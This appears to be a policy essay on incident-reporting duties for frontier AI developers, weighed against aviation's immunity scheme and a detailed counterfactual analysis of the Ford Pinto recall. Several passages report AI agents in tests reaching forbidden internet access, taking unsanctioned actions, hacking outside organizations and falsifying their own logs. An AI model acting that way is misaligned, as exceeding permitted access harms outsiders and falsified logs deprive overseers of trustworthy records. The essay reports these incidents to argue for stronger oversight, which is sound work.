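Suppose a test costs *c* and finds a reportable failure with probability *p*. Finding the failure is worth *v* to the company, because it can fix the fault before it causes trouble. Reporting the failure costs *r* in staff time, bad publicity and legal risk. The company gains from the test only if *p*(*v* − *r*) is greater than *c*. A reporting duty raises *r*, so it discourages tests that were barely worthwhile, and if *r* exceeds *v* it discourages all of them. The effect is probably worst for dangers that would fall mainly on other people, because the company has less to gain from finding harm it won't bear.

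There is little direct evidence of how large this effect would be for AI. Developers also have their own reasons to test, such as learning what a model can do before a customer does. The objection applies much more strongly to a duty to report test scores than to a duty to report what agents did to other people's computers during a test, because a company can avoid the second kind of report by building a better sandbox, which is a desirable result.

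Arnold and Llerena offer several replies. One is that the government could set minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company could not legally skip them. But it is easier to require a test than to require effort, and a half-hearted search for a dangerous ability may well miss it. The FRONTIER Act's July text would have had Commerce set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and outside reviewers judge whether the frameworks were adequate. If the revised bill has no binding standards, companies may still largely choose their own tests.

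Arnold and Llerena also favor reports on a regular schedule. A quarterly report is due whether the tests went well or badly, so canceling one test doesn't remove the duty. That reply works only if the report must contain some raw information, such as the number of test runs and of unauthorized actions, and not just the summary of the company's own assessments that the state laws require. METR has argued that regular reports also save time and give companies less reason to rush their assessments before a launch.

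A third reply is to let companies submit anonymous or combined reports, so that they risk less by being honest. This is less convincing for frontier AI than for most industries, because there are so few frontier developers that an official or competitor could often guess which one had sent a report.

### Limited immunity in aviation

Aviation has tried immunity for longer than almost any other industry. It began after a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early in autumn 1974 and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines' crews. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

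Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects accounts of errors and close calls from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others. NASA removes names before it shares the reports, and it has no power to punish anyone. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally avoids a fine or a suspended license from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A pilot also loses it if the FAA has found another violation in the previous five years.

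The system has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people trust it but doesn't prove that it prevents crashes, since flying became safer for many other reasons over the same period. NASA also cautions that the number of voluntary reports on a problem cannot show how often the problem occurs. Wei and Heim cite better figures for a neighboring FAA program. By one estimate, 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems, and at least ten other sources added to the reports in the main system. But hardly anyone is blamed for a wildlife collision, so these figures provide little evidence about whether immunity persuades people to admit mistakes.

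The analogy between aviation and AI is weakest on whom safe harbor protects. In aviation it mainly protects individuals, who risk their licenses and have little to gain from hiding an error that might kill them next time. For AI it would protect a large developer, which might report a fault, receive immunity and continue as before. GovAI sensibly proposes a pilot program rather than a permanent exemption. The program could limit protection to fines for the event itself, and withdraw it if the company hid facts, destroyed logs or failed to make repairs. Victims should keep their right to sue because they never agreed to the arrangement.

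A closer copy of the aviation system would let AI company staff report failures in confidence to a body that does not regulate their employer. The OpenAI team that saw forbidden internet access in May could have used such a channel. It would cost little, and Congress would not have to forgive any violations by companies.

### Secrets, unfixed flaws and crowded inboxes

Companies also worry that reports will reveal trade secrets. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer black out trade secrets in the documents it has to publish, but the developer would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the original for five years and give the government a full copy. Auditors might have to read sensitive material on the company's premises without taking notes. Incident reports would go only to officials with a specific need to see them and to state attorneys general who had asked for them. These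 rules seem to protect companies well enough, but they offer the public less, since the first yearly summary would omit company names and would not be due until January 2028.

Details that could help attackers need different treatment because they usually become less sensitive over time. A report explaining an unfixed software flaw is dangerous until the repair is ready and mostly harmless afterward, so a law could delay publication rather than prevent it. Arnold and Llerena add that other companies may use the same vulnerable software and that the government should be able to warn them. Developers may also hesitate to share lessons directly with competitors. A 2015 law lets companies exchange information on cyber threats without antitrust liability, and ArcaMax reports that the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have extended it through fiscal 2035. The 2015 law may not protect exchanges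 about agents that broke their operator's rules without any cyberattack.

Overloaded agencies are a more serious problem. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, the earlier draft authorized $100 million a year for three years and special pay for technical experts, while the July bill did little more than name the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from developers, but not every report from the public.

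The number of reports would depend heavily on how a reportable failure is defined. Anthropic found three hacked organizations in 141,006 test runs, or about one for every 47,000 runs. The British AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12, in a test that deliberately gave agents internet access. At the institute's rate, Anthropic's runs alone would have produced about 11,600 reports, more than NHTSA expects in a year from all companies combined under its crash-reporting order.

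A duty to report every near miss within 72 hours would therefore be a mistake. A better rule would probably require a prompt report when an agent reaches outsiders or takes control of a system it was not meant to use, and leave smaller failures for the quarterly report. The agency, rather than the company, should choose a sample of these smaller failures for the company to describe in full in that report.

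## Which reporting rules would have exposed the Pinto fuel tank sooner

If Ford had been required to disclose failed crash tests, NHTSA would have learned of the Pinto's fuel tank problem in December 1970, more than seven years before the recall. But it probably would not have acted, because no deaths were known yet. NHTSA would more likely have secured an early recall by asking Ford for its files when the 1974 petition arrived. It already had that power, and using it might have brought the recall forward by about three years.

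The dates in the table assume that each rule had applied since the Pinto's launch in September 1970, with its current deadline under American vehicle law, if it has one. The last column is a judgment based on NHTSA's refusal to open a case in 1974 and its willingness to open others on thin evidence in 1977.

| Rule | Earliest likely report | What it would have said | Would NHTSA have acted? |
|---|---|---|---|
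| Report once the maker decides there is a defect | 15 June 1978 | What NHTSA already knew | It already had |
| Reports of death and injury claims, with field reports | March to December 1973 | Pintos had burned after rear-end crashes | Possibly, once the petition arrived |
| Disclosure of failed tests | December 1970 | The tank leaked at about 20 mph, and how | Probably not before 1974 |
| Petitions answered by a deadline | August 1974 | Why NHTSA was refusing | Probably not |
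| Official testing and demands for documents | Summer 1974 | Crash tests, field reports and repair prices | Probably |
| Protection for employees who report | No firm date | Whatever the employee knew or copied | Probably, if documents came too |
| Publication of what makers file | Same as the filing | Nothing new to NHTSA | More likely than without it |

### Waiting for Ford to find a defect

Ford announced the recall on Friday, 9 June 1978, and wrote its defect report the following Thursday. Today's deadline of five working days would have fallen a day later, so it would not have made Ford report any sooner.

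Ford's recall group twice considered the tank and voted against a recall. Carelessness doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since Penn State, where the former recall coordinator Dennis Gioia later taught, describes Ford's process for evaluating possible recalls as painstaking. But if a company's review finds no defect, however careful the review, the company has nothing to report.

The rule would have worked better if it had required Ford to report to NHTSA whenever its recall group formally considered a safety problem, whatever the vote. The group had the crash tests at its second review, some time between 1973 and 1975. NHTSA would have received the evidence along with Ford's argument that other small cars were nearly as bad. Companies could avoid such a rule by discussing problems informally, so it would need to cover more than formal reviews.

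### Claims and field reports

A Pinto fire killed Lily Gray and burned Richard Grimshaw in 1972. If a claim reached Ford before the end of that year, the early-warning rule would have required a report by 1 March 1973. NHTSA would have learned that a Pinto had burned, one person had died and another was hurt, but not the speed of the impact, which was still in dispute at the trial in 1978.

Field reports would have been more useful. They were reaching Ford's recall office by about the summer of 1973. Ford would have had until 14 December to send NHTSA copies of those that arrived between July and September. When the Center for Auto Safety's petition came four months later, NHTSA could have compared the lawyers' cases with those in Ford's reports.

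That might have been enough for a case, but in 2007 NHTSA had a state trooper's explanation of the General Motors ignition fault and overlooked it.

### Failed crash tests

A rule that requires companies to report failed tests needs a benchmark for failure, and the choice of benchmark changes the reporting date by years. If "failed" meant failing a federal standard in force, Ford would have had nothing to report, because no rear-impact standard covered Pintos built before September 1976.

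The 20 mph moving-barrier test that NHTSA proposed in 1969 is a better benchmark, since Ford had publicly supported it. On 15 December 1970 a Pinto's filler pipe came out in that kind of test at 19.5 mph. A strict rule could also have treated any leak as a reportable failure. A Department of Transportation contractor took roughly that view in December 1971, writing that any spilled fuel should count as unsafe because something may always ignite it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety later reprinted the passage. If such a rule had existed in early 1969 and covered prototypes, Ford would have had to report the tests on its altered Capris a year and a half before the Pinto's launch.

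Ford could still have changed the design fairly cheaply then. According to *1978*, making the factory tools for a new car took 18 months, so Ford must have started on them around early 1969. But Mother Jones reported that the machinery was already tooled when engineers found the problem. Either way, NHTSA could not recall a car that had not been built, so it would have had to act through a standard.

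The December 1970 test came at a better moment for a recall. Ford had sold just over 100,000 Pintos by January 1971, compared with the 1.4 million it had to offer to repair in 1978. In the spring of 1971, Ford was asking owners to bring in almost every Pinto so that dealers could modify the air cleaner. Dealers could have fitted a tank shield and a longer filler pipe on the same visit, if Ford had had the parts.

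But NHTSA was rewriting its proposed standard that winter and had no reports of burned Pintos, so it would probably have treated the test as evidence for the standard. Disclosure alone would not have persuaded Ford to improve the car either. *1978* quotes a confidential memo of 26 October 1971 that ruled out further improvements to the 1973 and later models until "required by law". The main benefit would have come in 1974, when NHTSA could have read the petition with the crash test already in its files.

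Requiring a company to report when it misses its own targets also gives it a reason to set low ones. Ford might not have adopted the 20 mph target if missing it had required a report to the government.

### Answering the 1974 petition

NHTSA now aims to answer public petitions within 120 days. Under that target, a petition that arrived in April 1974 would be due an answer by late August. At the agency's recent average of 339 days, the answer would have come in the spring of 1975, still more than two years before the case opened.

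NHTSA would probably have refused the petition. A written refusal would still have had some value, because the Center for Auto Safety says its petition "languished". The Center could have learned from the refusal what was missing, such as more cases or better evidence of impact speeds, and asked its network of lawyers for it. But nobody in that network had Ford's tests. The deadline would have been much more effective if NHTSA also had to ask the maker for its records before refusing.

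### Asking Ford for its files

NHTSA's power to demand records dated from 1966. If it had requested Ford's records in May 1974 and allowed two months for a reply, it could have had the crash tests, the field reports and the 1971 repair prices by July. A similar request about cooling fans in 1977 got NHTSA far more reports than it already had.

Ford might have read a vague request narrowly, so NHTSA would have needed to ask specifically for rear-impact tests, including those on prototypes.

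The tests would probably have persuaded NHTSA to open a case. In 1977 and 1978, the first repairs came 13 months after NHTSA opened its case. At the same pace, a case opened in July 1974 would have led to repairs in August 1975. The repairs would likely have come later than that, because Ford might still have been designing the parts in 1975. Ford's letter to owners, a copy of which is in Ditlow's file, describes the repair parts as similar in function to ones developed for the 1977 models, although Ford had priced a plastic shield in 1971.

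NHTSA's crash tests would have been less persuasive than Ford's own. *1978* reports that in 1978 the agency put the Pinto's "fire threshold" at between 30 and 35 mph when a full-size car hit it from behind. Ford's engineers had recorded leaks at about 20 mph. A leak does not always start a fire, but Ford would have found it harder to defend a tank it knew leaked at 20 mph than a car that caught fire at 35.

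### Employees and publication

Ford's test engineers could have reported the leaks at any time after early 1969. Nothing in the record shows that any of them wanted to, and the engineers responsible for the Pinto's parts approved those parts. Gioia voted against a recall even after he learned of the tests, so legal protection would not have made him a whistleblower. Harley Copp, who had run the crash-testing program, became a major source for the press only around 1977. Protection might have brought him forward sooner, but there is no way to know how much sooner.

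Today's program for rewarding employees who report defects would not have helped, because it pays only when penalties exceed $1 million and the 1966 Act capped them at $400,000.

The value of publishing defect reports depends on what makers have to file. Under the 1966 rules, publishing all of Ford's notices would have revealed nothing about the tank. If Ford had had to file its crash tests, publication would have let insurers, lawyers and rival engineers read them and would have put pressure on NHTSA. There is good evidence that publicity could move the agency, since in August 1977 it opened its case the day after a press conference about facts it could have demanded years before. Official death figures would also have made it harder for the press to repeat Mother Jones's unsupported count of 500 deaths.

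### How long it takes to count deaths

Death reports could also have exposed the tank defect by showing that Pintos burned more often than similar cars, but a rough calculation shows that this would have been slow.

The first step is to estimate how long Pintos had been exposed to the risk. The table measures this in *car-years*, each equal to one car in use for one year. We assume that cars of each model year were in use for half of that year and all of every later year.

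| Year | Pintos built | Car-years in the year (millions) | Running total (millions) | Deaths so far at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 352,402 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 1972 | 480,405 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 2.4 |
| 1973 | 484,512 | 1.08 | 1.84 | 5.6 |
| 1974 | 544,209 | 1.59 | 3.43 | 10.5 |
| 1975 | 223,763 | 1.97 | 5.41 | 16.5 |
| 1976 | 290,132 | 2.23 | 7.64 | 23.4 |
| January to June 1977 | – | 1.19 | 8.82 | 27.0 |

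NHTSA's count of 27 deaths over 8.82 million car-years comes to 3.06 per million car-years. That is close to the 2.74 in Ford's analysis for 1975 to 1980, so the estimate is at least plausible.

Suppose this rate was twice the average for small cars, so that the average was 1.53. Deaths from a rare cause vary by chance from year to year, roughly following a Poisson distribution. If *μ* deaths are expected, the probability of exactly *k* is e<sup>−*μ*</sup>*μ*<sup>*k*</sup>/*k*!. A regulator wants an alarm level that an average car would reach by chance no more than 5 percent of the time, but that a car with double the rate would reach at least 80 percent of the time. The smallest expected counts that meet both conditions are about 9 deaths at the average rate and 18 at double the rate, with an alarm level of 15 deaths.

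At 1.53 deaths per million car-years, 9 deaths would be expected over 5.9 million car-years. Pintos reached that total in about March 1976, five and a half years after the launch. If NHTSA had started counting only in January 1975, when its national database of fatal crashes began, it would not have reached that total until about September 1977, a month after it actually opened the case.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

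- No Pinto was scrapped before mid-1977, and the risk per car stayed constant.
- The 27 deaths are a complete count and cover every body style, including station wagons.
- The regulator knows the average for small cars exactly.
- Each death is an independent event. In fact one crash can kill several people, as in Indiana in 1978, which makes the counts more erratic and the wait longer.
- Reports arrive at once, and the regulator tests the count only once.

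The next table varies the ratio and the number of cars. The Pinto's rate stays at 3.06, and the class average changes to fit the ratio.

| Pinto's rate compared with the average | Deaths that raise the alarm | Car-years needed (millions) | When Pintos reached that total | Wait with a steady 2 million cars | Wait with a steady 500,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7 | 3.0 | September 1974 | 1.5 years | 6 years |
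| 2 times | 15 | 5.9 | March 1976 | 3 years | 12 years |
| 1.5 times | 41 | 15 | Early 1980 | 8 years | 30 years |
| 1.22 times | About 160 | 56 | About 1997, if none were scrapped | 28 years | 113 years |

The last row uses the 22 percent excess in Ford's analysis. If that was the true difference, the cars would have worn out before there were enough deaths to detect it.

The number of cars matters even more when a regulator compares the deaths with an outside benchmark. Ford's analysis gave other small cars 2.24 deaths per million car-years. At that rate, 8.82 million car-years would produce about 20 deaths, and chance alone would produce 27 or more about 7 percent of the time, so 27 deaths would be only weak evidence of a defect. If scrapping and the exclusion of station wagons cut the car-years by a third, the expected number of deaths falls to 13, and the chance of 27 or more falls below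 one in a thousand. The 27 deaths could therefore look like bad luck or strong evidence of a defect, depending on the number of cars, which nobody had counted carefully.

Counting serious injuries as well as deaths would have helped. *Motor Vehicle Fires in Traffic Crashes* (Parsons, 1990), a NHTSA evaluation of the fuel-leak standard, estimated that passenger-car crashes with fires caused about 1,020 deaths and 2,900 serious injuries a year, which together make nearly four times as many cases as deaths alone. If the ratio was the same for Pintos, a doubled rate would have been detectable by about September 1973. With the petition's lower ratio of four injuries to three deaths, the date moves to June 1974. These dates are optimistic, because Parsons also found that crash records could not separate burns from impact injuries, and that nearly half of the recorded fires might have started before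 the crash.

### What an earlier recall was worth

If repairs had started in August 1975 instead of September 1978, they would have been available for roughly 7 million more car-years. At the estimated rate, about 22 people would have died in rear-end fire crashes over that period without a repair. In the early 1970s, about three-quarters of owners responded when a repair was free. At that response rate, the repair would have prevented about eight deaths if it reduced the risk from twice the average to the average. If the risk was only 22 percent above average to begin with, it would have prevented about three. Neither figure includes burn injuries.

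The Parsons study is a reason to take the lower estimate seriously. It used 14 years of national data on fatal crashes and more than 14 million police reports from five states, and found 14 percent fewer fires among cars built to the stronger standard but no significant fall in deaths. An earlier NHTSA evaluation had found a large fall, using three years of data from one state. A better tank may have helped the Pinto more than most cars, since the study averages over models that were already safer. Even so, the death toll in the hundreds is wrong, so it gives no reason to expect that an earlier recall would have saved hundreds of lives.

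### Evidence that NHTSA already had

A skeptic could say that none of the reporting rules would have mattered, because NHTSA already had evidence and ignored it. By April 1974 the agency had the insurance institute's crash results, the petition, and a report in which the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, blamed a fuel tank for the loss of a police cruiser in a fairly slow collision.

NHTSA neglected evidence it already had, which is a strong objection to rules that would only send it more paperwork. The objection is weaker against requiring Ford to disclose its tests, because the evidence from 1973 did not single out the Pinto, and a test in which the Pinto leaked fuel at 19.5 mph would have raised a more specific question. Still, the agency's neglect is the main reason to rate a duty on NHTSA to ask and answer as highly as any duty on Ford to report.

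### Would other small cars have failed too?

The Pinto might not have stood out even if every maker had disclosed its tests. Ford's recall group thought competing cars were nearly as bad. In WardsAuto, an anonymous Ford manager called the exploding Pinto a myth, citing the law professor Gary Schwartz.

Overall death rates are too broad to show whether the Pinto's fuel tank was unusually dangerous, because they include deaths that didn't involve fire. One such rate is the 274 deaths per million AMC Gremlins in 1975, which Automobile and American Life (2016) takes from Schwartz. Parsons found no relationship between a car's weight and its chance of catching fire in a fatal crash, which makes it harder to argue that the Pinto's fires were inevitable in a small car. The Chevrolet Vega, also a small car, passed rear-impact tests that the Pinto failed.

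If every maker had disclosed its test results, they would have been useful whatever they showed. If the Pinto was unusually weak, NHTSA would have had grounds for a recall. If most small cars leaked fuel at 20 mph, it would have had grounds to finish the standard years earlier, which would have protected far more people than recalling one model, though the existing Pintos might still have gone unrepaired.

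### Hindsight

An official in 1973 would have had to pick out the important signals from many others, without the hindsight we have now. The lawyer's letter in Carter's file was about a Ford Cortina, and the safety board's report was about a police car. The institute had also seen a 1964 Mercury Comet catch fire in an earlier crash test. Ford's recall office alone was running about 100 campaigns.

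Suppose NHTSA ran the statistical test on 100 car models, one of which really had double the average rate of fire deaths. The test would detect that model four times in five, but it would also flag about five of the other 99 by chance, so only about one in seven flagged models would really have the higher rate.

Such alarms are strong enough to justify sending the maker a letter but far too weak to justify ordering a recall. The rules that would have exposed the Pinto soonest would also flag many harmless cars, so the agency's response would need to take little work in each case. A request for crash tests meets that condition fairly easily, since the agency has little to do and a maker with good results can show them, but a full investigation of every model with a few burned cars does not.

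### Which rules exist today

The table shows which of the seven rules each reporting regime contains. "Narrow" means the law covers deaths and injuries only in certain serious cases.

| Regime | Maker finds a defect | Deaths and injuries | Failed tests | Petition deadline | Official tests or file demands | Employees | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cars, 1970 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | Partial |
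| US cars now | Yes | Claims | No | Yes | Yes | Rewards | Partial |
| US self-driving cars now | Yes | Claims and crashes | No | Yes | Yes | Rewards | Partial |
| California AI law | No | Narrow | Risk summaries | No | No | Protected | Yearly summary |
| New York AI law, from 2027 | No | Narrow | Risk summaries | No | Office may add duties | No section | Yearly summary |
| Illinois AI law, from 2027 | No | Narrow | Risk summaries | No | Private audits from 2028 | Protected | Yearly summary |
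| EU high-risk systems, from late 2027 | Yes | Serious incidents | No | No | Yes | General EU law | No |
| EU general-purpose models | No | Serious incidents | No separate duty | No | Yes | General EU law | No |

No regime requires makers to disclose failed tests as such, although that rule would have exposed the Pinto's defect earliest. The state AI laws come closest, because they require large developers to summarize their own assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. In a similar summary in 1971, Ford might truthfully have said only that it was studying rear impacts and expected to meet future standards.

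The AI laws also set no deadline for answering outsiders. California accepts reports from the public but may leave them unread, so a petitioner there could wait as long as the Center for Auto Safety did. The EU has much stronger power than the American states to demand companies' files, and the European Commission has begun to use it with OpenAI and Anthropic. NHTSA had the same power in 1974 but failed to use it.

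### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Ford sold cars with the same basic tank layout for six model years, so evidence about one Pinto applied to two million others. AI products change much faster. The Waymo software recalled over its behavior around school buses was in use for 89 days, less time than an early-warning report can take to reach NHTSA. A regulator that waits for a pattern may find that the faulty version has been replaced and that nobody knows whether the new version has the same fault. Prompt, detailed reports of single failures are therefore more valuable for AI than they were for cars, and quarterly totals are less valuable.

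There are also few comparable units to count. Waymo's work-zone recall in June 2026 covered 3,871 driving systems. A fleet of that size would need about 1,500 years to accumulate the 5.9 million car-years in the Pinto calculation. Actual questions about robotaxis can be answered sooner, because robotaxis drive more than private cars and ordinary crashes are much more common than fire deaths. For the most advanced AI models, even defining an average is hard. Runs with unsanctioned actions were nearly 4,000 times as common in the British AI Security Institute's tests as hacked organizations were in Anthropic's tests, but these are different kinds of event, so the ratio is almost no guide to whose models were safer.

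Ford's failed tests wrecked its own cars and indicated future harm, but in 2026 AI agents harmed outsiders during testing. A law that applied only after a product went on sale would not have covered those events, so whether an AI test result counts as an incident has to depend on whether the agent affected outsiders or their systems. This distinction also limits the risk that a reporting duty discourages testing.

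The last difference makes it easier to investigate AI than cars. AI developers keep central logs that they can search for earlier incidents, whereas a fire destroyed much of the evidence in a Pinto. Investigators who demanded files could therefore learn more from an AI company than they would have from Ford. But the developer controls the logs and decides how long to keep them, and OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their logs. A regulator would need a rule requiring developers to preserve the records from the first sign of trouble and to keep copies that neither the agents nor the staff running them can alter.
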